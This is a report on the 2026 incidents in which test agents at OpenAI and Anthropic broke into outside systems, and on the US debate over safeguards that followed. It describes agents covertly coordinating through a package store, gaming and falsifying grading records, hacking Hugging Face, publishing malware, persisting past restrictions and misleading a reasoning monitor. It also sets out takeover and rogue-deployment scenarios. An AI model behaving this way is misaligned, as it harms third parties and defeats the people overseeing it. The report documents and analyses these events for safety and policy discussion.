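# The US dispute over AI safeguards after the 2026 agent breakouts

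## The 2026 breakouts and the rules in force when they happened

Since the summer of 2026, politicians and technology companies in the United States have argued over what the makers of the most capable AI models should have to do to control them. The argument became urgent because AI systems being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading companies, reached the open internet and broke into outsiders' computers without being told to. OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July, and Anthropic made disclosures on 30 July, 9 September and 9 October. A British government institute, Meta and Google also had incidents. Proposals since then range from placing outside inspectors at the companies to creating a legal power to switch a model off. Congress had not agreed on any of them by late October, and the November elections then changed which party will control it.

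### Why developers test agents' hacking skills

An AI model on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by itself, using tools such as a browser or a command line. It runs a command, reads the result and decides what to try next, sometimes continuing for a day or more without a person stepping in.

Frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta) test whether their agents can hack. A model that can find and exploit software flaws would be useful to criminals, so developers want to know how well it can hack before they decide which safeguards to release it with. In the usual exercise, called "capture the flag", the tester hides a piece of secret data, the flag, on a target machine, and the agent has to break in and retrieve it. Testers switch off the filters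 that would block such work in a public product so that they can measure the agent's full ability. OpenAI does this with ExploitGym, the test at the centre of the July incident.

The agent is then a capable hacker with an order to attack and no filters. The sandbox keeps the exercise safe. It is an isolated computing environment that is supposed to have no route to the company's own systems or the public internet, or only a narrow one that the company controls. The agent can attack anything it finds inside the sandbox because nothing there is real.

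A breakout is an event in which an agent under test or in internal use acts on outside systems that its developer did not mean it to touch. The term fits OpenAI's case best, because the agent there got through a gap in a barrier. In Anthropic's hacking tests, the barrier was missing because of a configuration error, and in the British test, the testers themselves had allowed internet access.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

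Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The trouble had started two months earlier, in training runs unrelated to hacking.

On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not reach. It tried to get out through Artifactory, software that OpenAI ran to let agents install code packages without contacting the internet directly. The attempt failed and left a stray file. Four days later another agent, stuck on a different missing file, left a note in the same place: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and wrote their own, and they began using the package store as a message board. By 26 May agents were using what they had learned there to reach the internet. Around that time, a team inside OpenAI saw some of this activity.

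On 26 June, agents in a hacking test took administrator control of the package store. A monitoring alert went off the next day, but the staff on call traced it to the test and advised that the run did not need to stop. The activity continued until it knocked the store offline late on 4 July. OpenAI then blocked the routes it had found and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. By OpenAI's account, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet see the significance of agents writing to one another.

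A new message board appeared on 8 July. Most people in the dispute cite figures for what followed from a Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reported the testimony of Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that studies the abilities and risks of AI models. Painter said that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, that roughly 1,200 of them joined the shared board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and that some 700 took part in the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) puts the number launched at "tens of thousands", but its other figures match. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained for persistence and for working with other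 agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, without its usual filters.

The agents mostly used the board to cheat. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI reviewing the messages and about 1,300 records of individual runs, which included the agents' written reasoning. Each ExploitGym task requires the agent to break a program through one specified weakness, but this is impossible for an estimated 30 to 40 percent of the programs, which the test's designers had not intended. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. According to the Redwood member of the team (Greenblatt, 2026), the agents found a way within four hours to work out the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything.

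The agents had concluded from the published paper on ExploitGym that the scorer would also read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had obtained its flag by cheating. So instead of submitting the flag, hundreds of them spent the following days trying to swap the target programs for easier ones, falsify the records, or tamper with the grading itself. One agent sent out hundreds of work assignments. Others gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that would help the rest. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's version of the test never checked how agents had obtained their flags, and simply submitting the flag would have worked.

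The agents hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face and learn from them how the scorer worked. On 10 July an agent came across valid Hugging Face credentials that someone had left exposed online, and it shared them on the board. The next day the agents got their own commands to run on Hugging Face's servers, and agents left the other projects on the board to join the attack. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents that METR followed through this period took part. Within 13 hours of first running code, they had administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's machines. Many of the runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July.

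Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI, the agents' developer, did. It announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. On 20 July, after a separate alert about agents taking over parts of OpenAI's research network, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Only then did they realise that the two companies were probably investigating the same intruder.

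The agents ran code on 41 of the server workers behind Hugging Face's dataset service and took full control of at least one production machine. They obtained production credentials and a limited amount of internal data, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some customers' private datasets. One agent altered a private repository and proposed the change for adoption, but it was not adopted. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* adds that the agents used exposed credentials to enter four accounts at four other services, two of them only to read, and that OpenAI counted roughly 17,600 attacker actions in all. OpenAI's customer data was not affected. Judging by the published accounts, the intrusion was deep and involved a good deal of copying but little or no destruction.

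These facts are fairly firm, but their significance is less settled, and OpenAI's own interpretation changed within a month. On 28 July the company said it had found no evidence of similar behaviour by other models or agents. Malwarebytes' *OpenAI explains how its AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI was presenting the breach as an isolated event. OpenAI's technical report in August made that description hard to defend. It described the May message board, the June takeover, and a further episode on 19 July in which agents running on a different unreleased model regained administrator access inside OpenAI. It also conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

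OpenAI and METR have a smaller disagreement about the agents' motive. OpenAI called the agents' actions "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations". But according to METR, many of the agents were already sure that their tasks had no solution and wanted a passing score anyway. Painter told the senators that the attack was "just an offshoot" of the cheating, and that the agents had spent days trying to conceal what they had done.

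At least 20 percent of the agents whose records METR examined showed a clear interest in tampering with those records, and about 7 percent of the records contain faked entries, all of them small and obvious trials. In every case METR saw where an agent wrote down a reason, the aim was to trick the automated scorer, not the people at OpenAI. This makes the behaviour less like a plot against human oversight than the word "conceal" suggests, but it is still not very comforting, because the same method would also deceive people who read the records. Confusion does not explain much of the behaviour either. The agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task and unethical, and that they joined in because it would help the board's research and because they tended to help their peers.

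METR acknowledged several limits to its evidence. OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine and could redact non-public information, though METR reported no important redactions beyond those it flagged. There was so much text that the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They found no deliberate lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught any. The agreed questions did not cover why training had produced such behaviour.

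### Anthropic's three disclosures

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic halted its hacking tests on 23 July and a week later published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three incidents came from capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside firm, Irregular. The instructions told Claude, Anthropic's model, that it was in a simulation without internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

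In one exercise, the invented target company's name happened to match a real company's web address. Across four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In all four, the model eventually recognized in its written reasoning that the system was real, but continued anyway. Anthropic judged this the most serious of the three incidents in its effects, and added in September that the model had deleted records.

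Claude Mythos 5, a newer model, published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry where most Python users get their packages. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. The agent collected credentials from one of these systems, which belonged to a security company, and used them to get further into the company's systems. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then convinced itself that the internet was fake, partly because the date on the machines was 2026.

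An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after identifying the company as unrelated to the exercise. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything.

At that point, Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software set up around a model, and alignment is whether the model's own conduct is what its developer intends. In the company's view, a model that has been told everything it can see is a simulation is arguably reasonable in treating everything that way. The company was also encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped of its own accord.

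Six weeks later, on 9 September, Anthropic took back much of this. It reported a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task. A much wider search, of about 481 million records, found nothing else of similar or worse severity. Anthropic also revised its diagnosis, which was the larger change. In July it had relied on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, and it now regretted making such strong claims on that basis.

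The new evidence came from experiments in which Anthropic's researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the PyPI run and edited what it saw. Stronger signs that the surroundings were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but made little difference to what it did. Only unambiguous proof stopped it. The researchers also showed the same outputs to fresh copies of the model without the preceding history, and these copies were much more likely to interpret them as coming from a real system. The model was therefore able to interpret the information, but in the middle of a task it tended to do so in whichever way let the task continue. Anthropic called this "biased reasoning", described the willingness to continue regardless of harm as "recklessness", and considered the conduct misaligned.

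Further tests also weakened the good news from July. When researchers reran the model that had stopped by itself, it kept attacking on most attempts. Opus 4.7 did somewhat better, going ahead much less often when researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack. In a simulated version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, against roughly 30 percent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The 30 percent figure is difficult to interpret because the newer models always stated first, correctly, that they were in a simulation. One of Anthropic's new monitoring systems, which checks a model's written reasoning after the fact, would have missed the PyPI attack because it too accepted the argument that nothing was real.

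Anthropic looked for signs that Claude had worked with other agents, hidden evidence of its actions or pursued a goal beyond the assigned exercise. It found none in any of the four incidents, which sets them apart from events at OpenAI. METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents independently.

The September interpretation is better supported because it is based on changing the evidence and observing what the model did, while the July interpretation relied on what the model said.

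It does not rule out the test set-up as a cause. Anthropic still holds that none of this would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. The two explanations point to different remedies, though. A company can repair a badly built sandbox, but that would not remove a disposition in the model, which would remain wherever the model ran next.

The 9 October disclosure covered milder behaviour across a wider range of work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes an automated test on 18 July in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page was about an unsolved killing and had a police tip form. Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but included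 no general rule about forms. The agent wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page described no one. It left the contact fields empty and submitted the form.

The tip went to spam, and nobody passed it on for investigation. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the Philadelphia police on 7 or 8 October (accounts differ). The police called the delay "unacceptable", and Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes their reminder that such "cases involve real victims, grieving families".

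Other cases in the same disclosure look more like the summer's break-ins. When Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university's online tool it needed for a scientific analysis, it exploited a flaw in the university's server and ran commands there. Mythos 5 obtained working access tokens from a local government's property map and used them to query the server behind it. During a researcher's statistics project, Mythos 5 also took data from a state agency's database without paying the agency's fee. Some cases involved federal websites, and Anthropic briefed the White House and notified the federal agencies without naming them publicly. Anthropic said the real-world impact was minimal and that, to its knowledge, no customer data was involved.

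*Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026) describes behaviour that Anthropic itself called "persistence", in which a model that cannot finish a task as given works around the restriction instead of stopping. The company rated these cases as significantly less severe than the earlier ones. It thought, plausibly, that the model wrote the homicide tip as example text to complete an exercise, not to mislead anyone. The police said that an AI system had presented invented information as though it came from a person with knowledge of a homicide, which is true whatever the model intended. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

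### The British test, Meta and Google

A faulty sandbox explains less about the UK AI Security Institute's case than about any of the others. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had deliberately given the models internet access. KRDO reported that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Most of the 10 involved Mythos 5, and the rest involved an OpenAI model. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

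As in Anthropic's own hacking tests, Mythos 5 was running without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic said in September that it planned to assess the model's behavior in the institute's runs as well.

CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing. In September it emerged that Google's Gemini had guessed its way into three real companies' websites during a test in May. Google says the model stopped each time. Bot Mutiny notes that Google did not disclose the incident until the *Wall Street Journal* approached it.

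### What the law required in July 2026

When the breakouts came to light, no federal statute set binding safety rules for frontier developers. Congress had not specified how secure a sandbox must be, or when a company must halt a test that has set off an alarm. President Trump's June executive order had called only for a voluntary framework for government access to new models before release. Some states, including California, had passed their own AI laws.

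General law still applied to the breakouts. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate subcommittee that injured parties might turn to state negligence and product-liability law, or to federal and state rules against unfair or deceptive practices. Criminal law is harder to apply because it traditionally requires proof that a person intended the act, and on the evidence so far nobody at OpenAI intended to break into Hugging Face. Ohm expected "a lot of confusing case law", as Liu reported, and would have preferred a clear statute. One nonprofit has already sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law.

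Senator Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, raised a different gap at the hearing. He said policymakers do not know how many such incidents there have been, because many may never become public. The known cases give him some support. Hugging Face detected its intruder, but the organisations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed nothing and learned of the attacks because Anthropic looked for them and reported what it found.

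The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that the first disclosures came after weeks of debate in the technology industry and the Trump administration about how government should respond to the latest models' capabilities. By late August, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, was arguing that the Hugging Face breach had exposed deep flaws in both the regulatory structures overseeing AI and the companies' own security. Mehta addressed his recommendations in *Out of Bounds* (2026) to the US government.

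## Developers' warnings that their systems may soon be hard to control

Mehta was writing from outside the industry, but within two weeks people who build the models were making a more alarming case. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Superintelligence means AI that outperforms the best people at everything. The post had more than 115 million views by the next day.

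Coxon's argument depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces their more capable successors. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reports that he expected this to produce "superhuman systems that can hack anything", which would acquire real power and resources. He wrote that the people building these systems "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade".

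Coxon did not expose any wrongdoing, although a headline in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called him a whistleblower. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what competition would lead to next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also thought that excessive fear of OpenAI and of China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead. His resignation is therefore evidence of what a researcher expects after four months at Anthropic and an earlier job at OpenAI, not evidence of a particular failure.

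Over the summer, more than 1,000 employees of top AI companies asked the US government to pace development, according to BetaKit's *Are AI labs "gambling with our lives"?* On 5 October, Coxon and other former insiders testified before the New York City Council, where one former OpenAI researcher warned that today's safety fixes may be "duct tape that will fall off later". Gioino (2026) reported in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* that representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not tell the council how big the risk was.

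### Amodei's argument

Four days after Coxon's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In it, he argues for pacing, which means deliberately improving AI capabilities more slowly than is possible so that safety work can keep up. He writes that two developments changed his mind.

One is the speed of AI progress. He writes that "since roughly this summer, AI has been advancing drastically faster", mainly because AI is getting better at building the next generation of AI. He thinks that if this goes unchecked, AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it.

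The other is the attack on Hugging Face, in which he sees a swarm of agents acting as a "fanatically devoted collective". He concedes that the attack hurt no one and did minimal economic damage, but he thinks a more capable and similarly misaligned swarm could have been catastrophic. He worries that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take control of "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a network of hijacked computers under one controller) and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

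The essay also explains why Amodei thinks slowing down would be useful now but would not have been in 2023, when a well-known open letter called for a pause. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying alignment on them would have been like "trying to study the psychology of humans by performing experiments on bacteria". Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can investigate, and he believes that an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the danger. Anthropic's experiments on biased reasoning give his view some support, because they needed a model that could carry out an attack.

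### How fast AI is speeding up AI research

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on how much of their own work AI now does. Anthropic's June report, *When AI builds itself*, says the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Warning*, the same report says Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May.

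Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, a company that studies deception by AI models, and collected later figures for the Senate hearing of 30 September. When researchers asked Claude to speed up the code for training a small model, it made the code 3 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. Hobbhahn writes in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026) that Claude now leads 26 percent of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February.

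OpenAI published figures on 6 September showing that in mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). The median researcher was spending more than $600 a day on computing for agents, and the heaviest users more than $7,000. Experiments per researcher were at their highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. The company said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated researcher, which would need much less direction, by March 2028.

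None of these figures measures how fast the models are improving. Agent-workdays measure effort put into research, although Kahn's article treats them as output. Code is closer to a result, but a company could write eight times as much and still have to wait for computing power or for someone to decide which experiments to run. OpenAI's post contains signs of such limits. More than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of the work researchers handed to agents.

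Computing power may be the harder limit. Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the essay *An Alien Mind* on the same day as the company's figures. He describes new algorithms largely as discoveries made while scaling up, and observes that meaningful progress on them tends to come with access to more computing power.

There is also evidence that progress was not speeding up, at least before the summer. In June the Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body set up by frontier developers, testified that the latest models did not represent a sudden jump. Early in 2025, researchers extended the trend on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, and predicted that the best score would rise from roughly 60 percent to 87 percent by early 2026, which was about right. Steady progress at that rate is still very fast. Amodei dates the acceleration to roughly this summer,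 so the earlier evidence does not contradict him, but the case for a break in the trend depends on a few months of mostly internal evidence.

*RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that many sceptics see a great distance between agents that write code for human engineers and an AI that improves itself, because the engineers still organise, direct and evaluate the work. Anthropic itself judged in its June report that software engineering would most likely keep accelerating while people kept control of model research.

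AI has been observed doing a growing share of the work, but the companies supply all the data. Amodei's "drastically faster" is a report based on information that outsiders cannot see. Pachocki, who has similar access, chose milder words. He says internal results lead him to expect that "this speed of progress could be sustained" into recursive self-improvement.

Hobbhahn told the senators that AI could take over the whole research process within two years. In his *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to forecast AI progress for OpenAI and now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, gave this about a 50 percent chance of happening by the end of 2028. Both forecasts are close to OpenAI's own target, but at least Hobbhahn relies on the companies' figures, so the agreement is weaker evidence than three independent estimates would be.

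### What the swarm did, and what a stronger one might do

The records largely support Amodei's description of the swarm. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, began the investigation assuming that a few agents had escaped separately. But *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) describes agents that pressed one another to accept "sacrifices" for the group, and several that volunteered and ended their own runs early.

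It is less clear that agents in general tend to behave this way. Nearly all of these agents ran on a model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents, and Anthropic found no cooperation between agents in its own four incidents. In September, Reuters reported a second episode, in which agents had hijacked a German website in May and turned it into a message board. Those agents were also OpenAI's. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reports that company officials had known for weeks and kept it quiet. Amodei argues that every developer should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. That is a sensible precaution, but the evidence for swarms still comes from one company.

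Pachocki points out that the agents did respect one limit, in that they did not try to trick people into giving them access. One reader of Cotra's post doubted that "rogue agency" was the right description and suggested that the system was just trying very hard to complete its task. Another asked why OpenAI had not unplugged the machines from the internet. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents off the internet, but they got out through the software it had provided for that purpose.

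The botnet forecast goes well beyond any of this. It would come true only if capabilities kept rising quickly, the next swarm were about as badly aligned as the last, and developers and defenders failed to stop it. Amodei presents it as a worry rather than a probability. The period he names begins in March 2027, so it is too early to tell whether the forecast is right.

Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial security firm, told the Senate hearing that somebody had used AI to try to break into the water utility of Monterrey, Mexico. The AI system pointed the attacker towards the network that runs the plant and quickly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default credentials. Liu reported Gaudette as saying that AI was not necessarily inventing new ways to attack such systems but was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry". Gaudette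 added that many small and midsize American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks. Simple precautions still work where people take them, which counts against the idea that one swarm could overrun the internet. Pachocki, however, thinks agents will become able to enter all but the most secure infrastructure, and that there is now a narrow window for using the best models to strengthen critical systems.

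Cotra's own forecast instead centers on the AI company. She calls the July attack "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating known six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test so that it passed. The next step in her forecast is a rogue deployment, in which agents keep running inside a company without its knowledge. Writing in late August, she thought frontier agents would probably be capable of this within six months. Such agents could weaken the monitoring meant to catch them and recruit newer models. As the company handed over more of its work, they could come to control how later systems are developed, and governments and armies might by then depend on those systems too.

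Cotra stresses that the views are her own. Readers objected that most ways of seizing power would not be available in six months, and she then explained further. One reader took her to mean that only the first step would come that soon. The investigators observed agents trying to fool an automated scorer. Cotra thinks the agents could easily have hidden from people if they had tried to. She may well be right, but this is an inference from their skills, since nobody has seen them try.

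### Losing sight of what models are thinking

Much of what is known about the breakouts comes from reading the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI has made reading this reasoning its main way of checking whether a model is behaving well. In training, it rewards the result and tries to leave the reasoning alone, because punishing bad thoughts might teach the model to stop writing them down. If the model gains nothing by hiding them, it may leave them where a monitor can find them.

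Pachocki writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on this method is "progressively diminishing", for several reasons. Agents now reason while they talk to people, use tools and exchange messages with other AIs. OpenAI has to supervise many of those exchanges, so what it grades is becoming harder to separate from what it leaves alone. Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. They can also do more without writing out their reasoning. He does not think these problems are insurmountable, and OpenAI is trying to combine the method with monitors that look directly at the network's internal activity.

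At the Senate hearing, Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked Hobbhahn how far away AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn answered. Researchers studying an OpenAI model the year before had found reasoning that was partly not in English and that they could not fully understand. Hobbhahn said other models could be trained to translate it, but he called that "a very brittle solution".

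This has already been observed, but only in some of the reasoning of some models. METR's investigators could follow why most of the July agents they studied had joined the attack, though they marked some passages as ones they were unsure how to interpret. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in early September, is much harder to monitor than earlier models, and Irwin reports that it left OpenAI employees "deeply concerned". Monitoring can also fail when the reasoning is readable, as it did when an argument by Mythos 5 misled an Anthropic monitor.

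In Pachocki's account, monitoring matters so much because the methods for training good behaviour are unreliable. One method is to reward a model for following written principles, but the model may not apply them in situations that training did not cover. He gives the Hugging Face attack as an example. Another is to build on the good behaviour already present in the text a model learns from. That behaviour tends to break down when later training pushes the model towards very hard goals, and the model learns to twist well-meaning thoughts to justify what it was going to do anyway. Pachocki thought this had probably happened in recent incidents involving another company's model. Three days later Anthropic published its finding of "biased reasoning" in Mythos 5, which is much the same fault.

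He concludes that no lab has solved these problems well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. Yet he also believes that the best reason to keep training smarter models quickly is to build defences against other AI. Kahn calls this argument circular because it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. Pachocki in effect replies that defence must not become "an excuse for recklessness". This leaves open who should judge when it has, and at present each company judges for itself.

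### Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, criticized how the company works today. He wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He resigned after three and a half years and gave his reasons in *The Atlantic* on 3 October.

OpenAI releases a product, looks for problems and improves its safeguards in response, a method it calls iterative deployment. Robinson called it trial and error, and wrote that it "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" and that "the scale of those failures is growing as systems get more capable" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). Learning from mistakes works as long as each one is small enough to survive, and he thought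 the company was approaching the point where they would be too large. He wanted AI developers to learn from nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup and slow planning so that a single human error cannot cause a disaster. He wrote that AI companies "don't know how" to work this way, "but other people do".

The July events fit his description quite well. OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble in May and June, fixed the gaps they found and restarted the tests. But a nuclear plant is a poor model in one respect, because its engineers know the physics of the reactor, while Pachocki says that developers have no satisfactory theory of how their systems will behave in new situations. Backup layers can still limit the damage from a fault that nobody can predict.

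OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company also said it was making sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage. That same week, OpenAI had shelved the launch of another Astra model that failed the company's safety tests, so the checks do sometimes stop a product. They are less help with a model used only inside the company. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reported that Alan Chan and Sam Manning, two research fellows who have written with researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, said companies had often not deployed safeguards on the models they run internally. The July agents were running inside OpenAI, mostly on a model it never meant to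 release.

Around the same time, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch reported no connection with Robinson's departure. The dismissals alone reveal little about OpenAI's safety work, since a company may have good grounds to act against a leak. But they may make remaining staff more careful about speaking, and much of this debate depends on what staff are willing to say.

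### Whether newer models behave better

Amodei assumes in his forecast that future models will have a similar level of misalignment, so the forecast would be weaker if each generation behaved better than the last. Some evidence suggests that models are improving in this way. Pachocki describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July attack.

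Anthropic put its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in a sandbox the company had deliberately weakened, and the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios. Mythos 5, the model behind the PyPI attack, had done so in 39 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3 percent, as Help Net Security (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

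The newer model also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version considered the possibility that it was in an alignment test in 96 percent of cases. Coxon had told Axios that models thinking about being tested was "just a daily fact of working with these AIs".

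A rate of bad behaviour as low as 3.1 percent could mean that the model has become better behaved as well as better at recognising tests, or that it holds back because it believes it is being watched. Believing that it is in a test can also make a model behave worse, as happened when Mythos 5 concluded that the internet was fake. A model that nearly always suspects a test might behave well out of habit, or it might treat a real system as another test.

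Low rates are also less reassuring when a company runs many agents at once. If each of 50 agents independently had a 3.1 percent chance of misbehaving, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.969⁵⁰, or about 79 percent. This is an illustration, not an estimate, because real agents are not independent and Anthropic built its scenarios to tempt the model. But in July, a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the others.

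The drop from 39 percent is large, but it would be much more encouraging if the model behaved equally well when it did not suspect a test. Progress has not been smooth at OpenAI either. The Astra model that failed the company's tests in late September came after the one Pachocki had praised.

### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Many people suspect the companies' motives, and a warning that a product may soon be too powerful to control does also imply that it is very powerful. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). This suspicion predates the breakouts. Quartz read an essay that Amodei published in January partly as a "positioning statement", and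 Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic called for an industry-wide pause in June while it was preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion.

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, has answered that the company always aimed to "tell the whole story", benefits as well as risks. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), which quotes him, judged that Anthropic was positioning itself but that its statements about self-improvement were still real. Amodei mentions in his essay that people accuse Anthropic of hype and of regulatory capture, which means bending rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. The newsletter writer Saanya Ojha had earlier rejected the charge in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, seeing Amodei as someone who feels obliged to describe what he thinks is coming.

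Coxon's conduct is better evidence against the charge of hype than anyone's assurances. He left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, and said he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still holds shares in OpenAI, but he is unlikely to have accused the whole industry of gambling with people's lives in order to raise their price. The companies' handling of their own incidents does not look much like hype either. OpenAI at first presented the July attack as isolated and kept quiet about the German website.

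There is more evidence for the charge about rules. Pachocki wants governments to turn commitments that the companies wrote for themselves, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, into mandatory standards. Outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies would enforce them, which would limit the companies' control over compliance but not their influence over what the standards contain. Amodei says that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A competitor trying to catch up might take that to mean that the leading companies would keep their lead.

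The developers' self-interest matters most in judging claims that outsiders cannot check, above all the claim that progress has sped up drastically since the summer. It matters much less for claims about the swarm, which METR investigated using the agents' own messages and records. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

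Critics also say that the warnings would hurt makers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, copy and run. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their leading models through their own systems, so they can monitor use and withdraw a model that proves dangerous. Nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have already copied. A rule requiring every release to be reversible would therefore be fairly easy for the two companies to follow, but could shut out an open-weight rival altogether. The difficulty of recalling open-weight models is also a reason for concern about them, whoever raises it, because a developer could not switch off one that behaved like the July agents.

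## Slowing development by agreement

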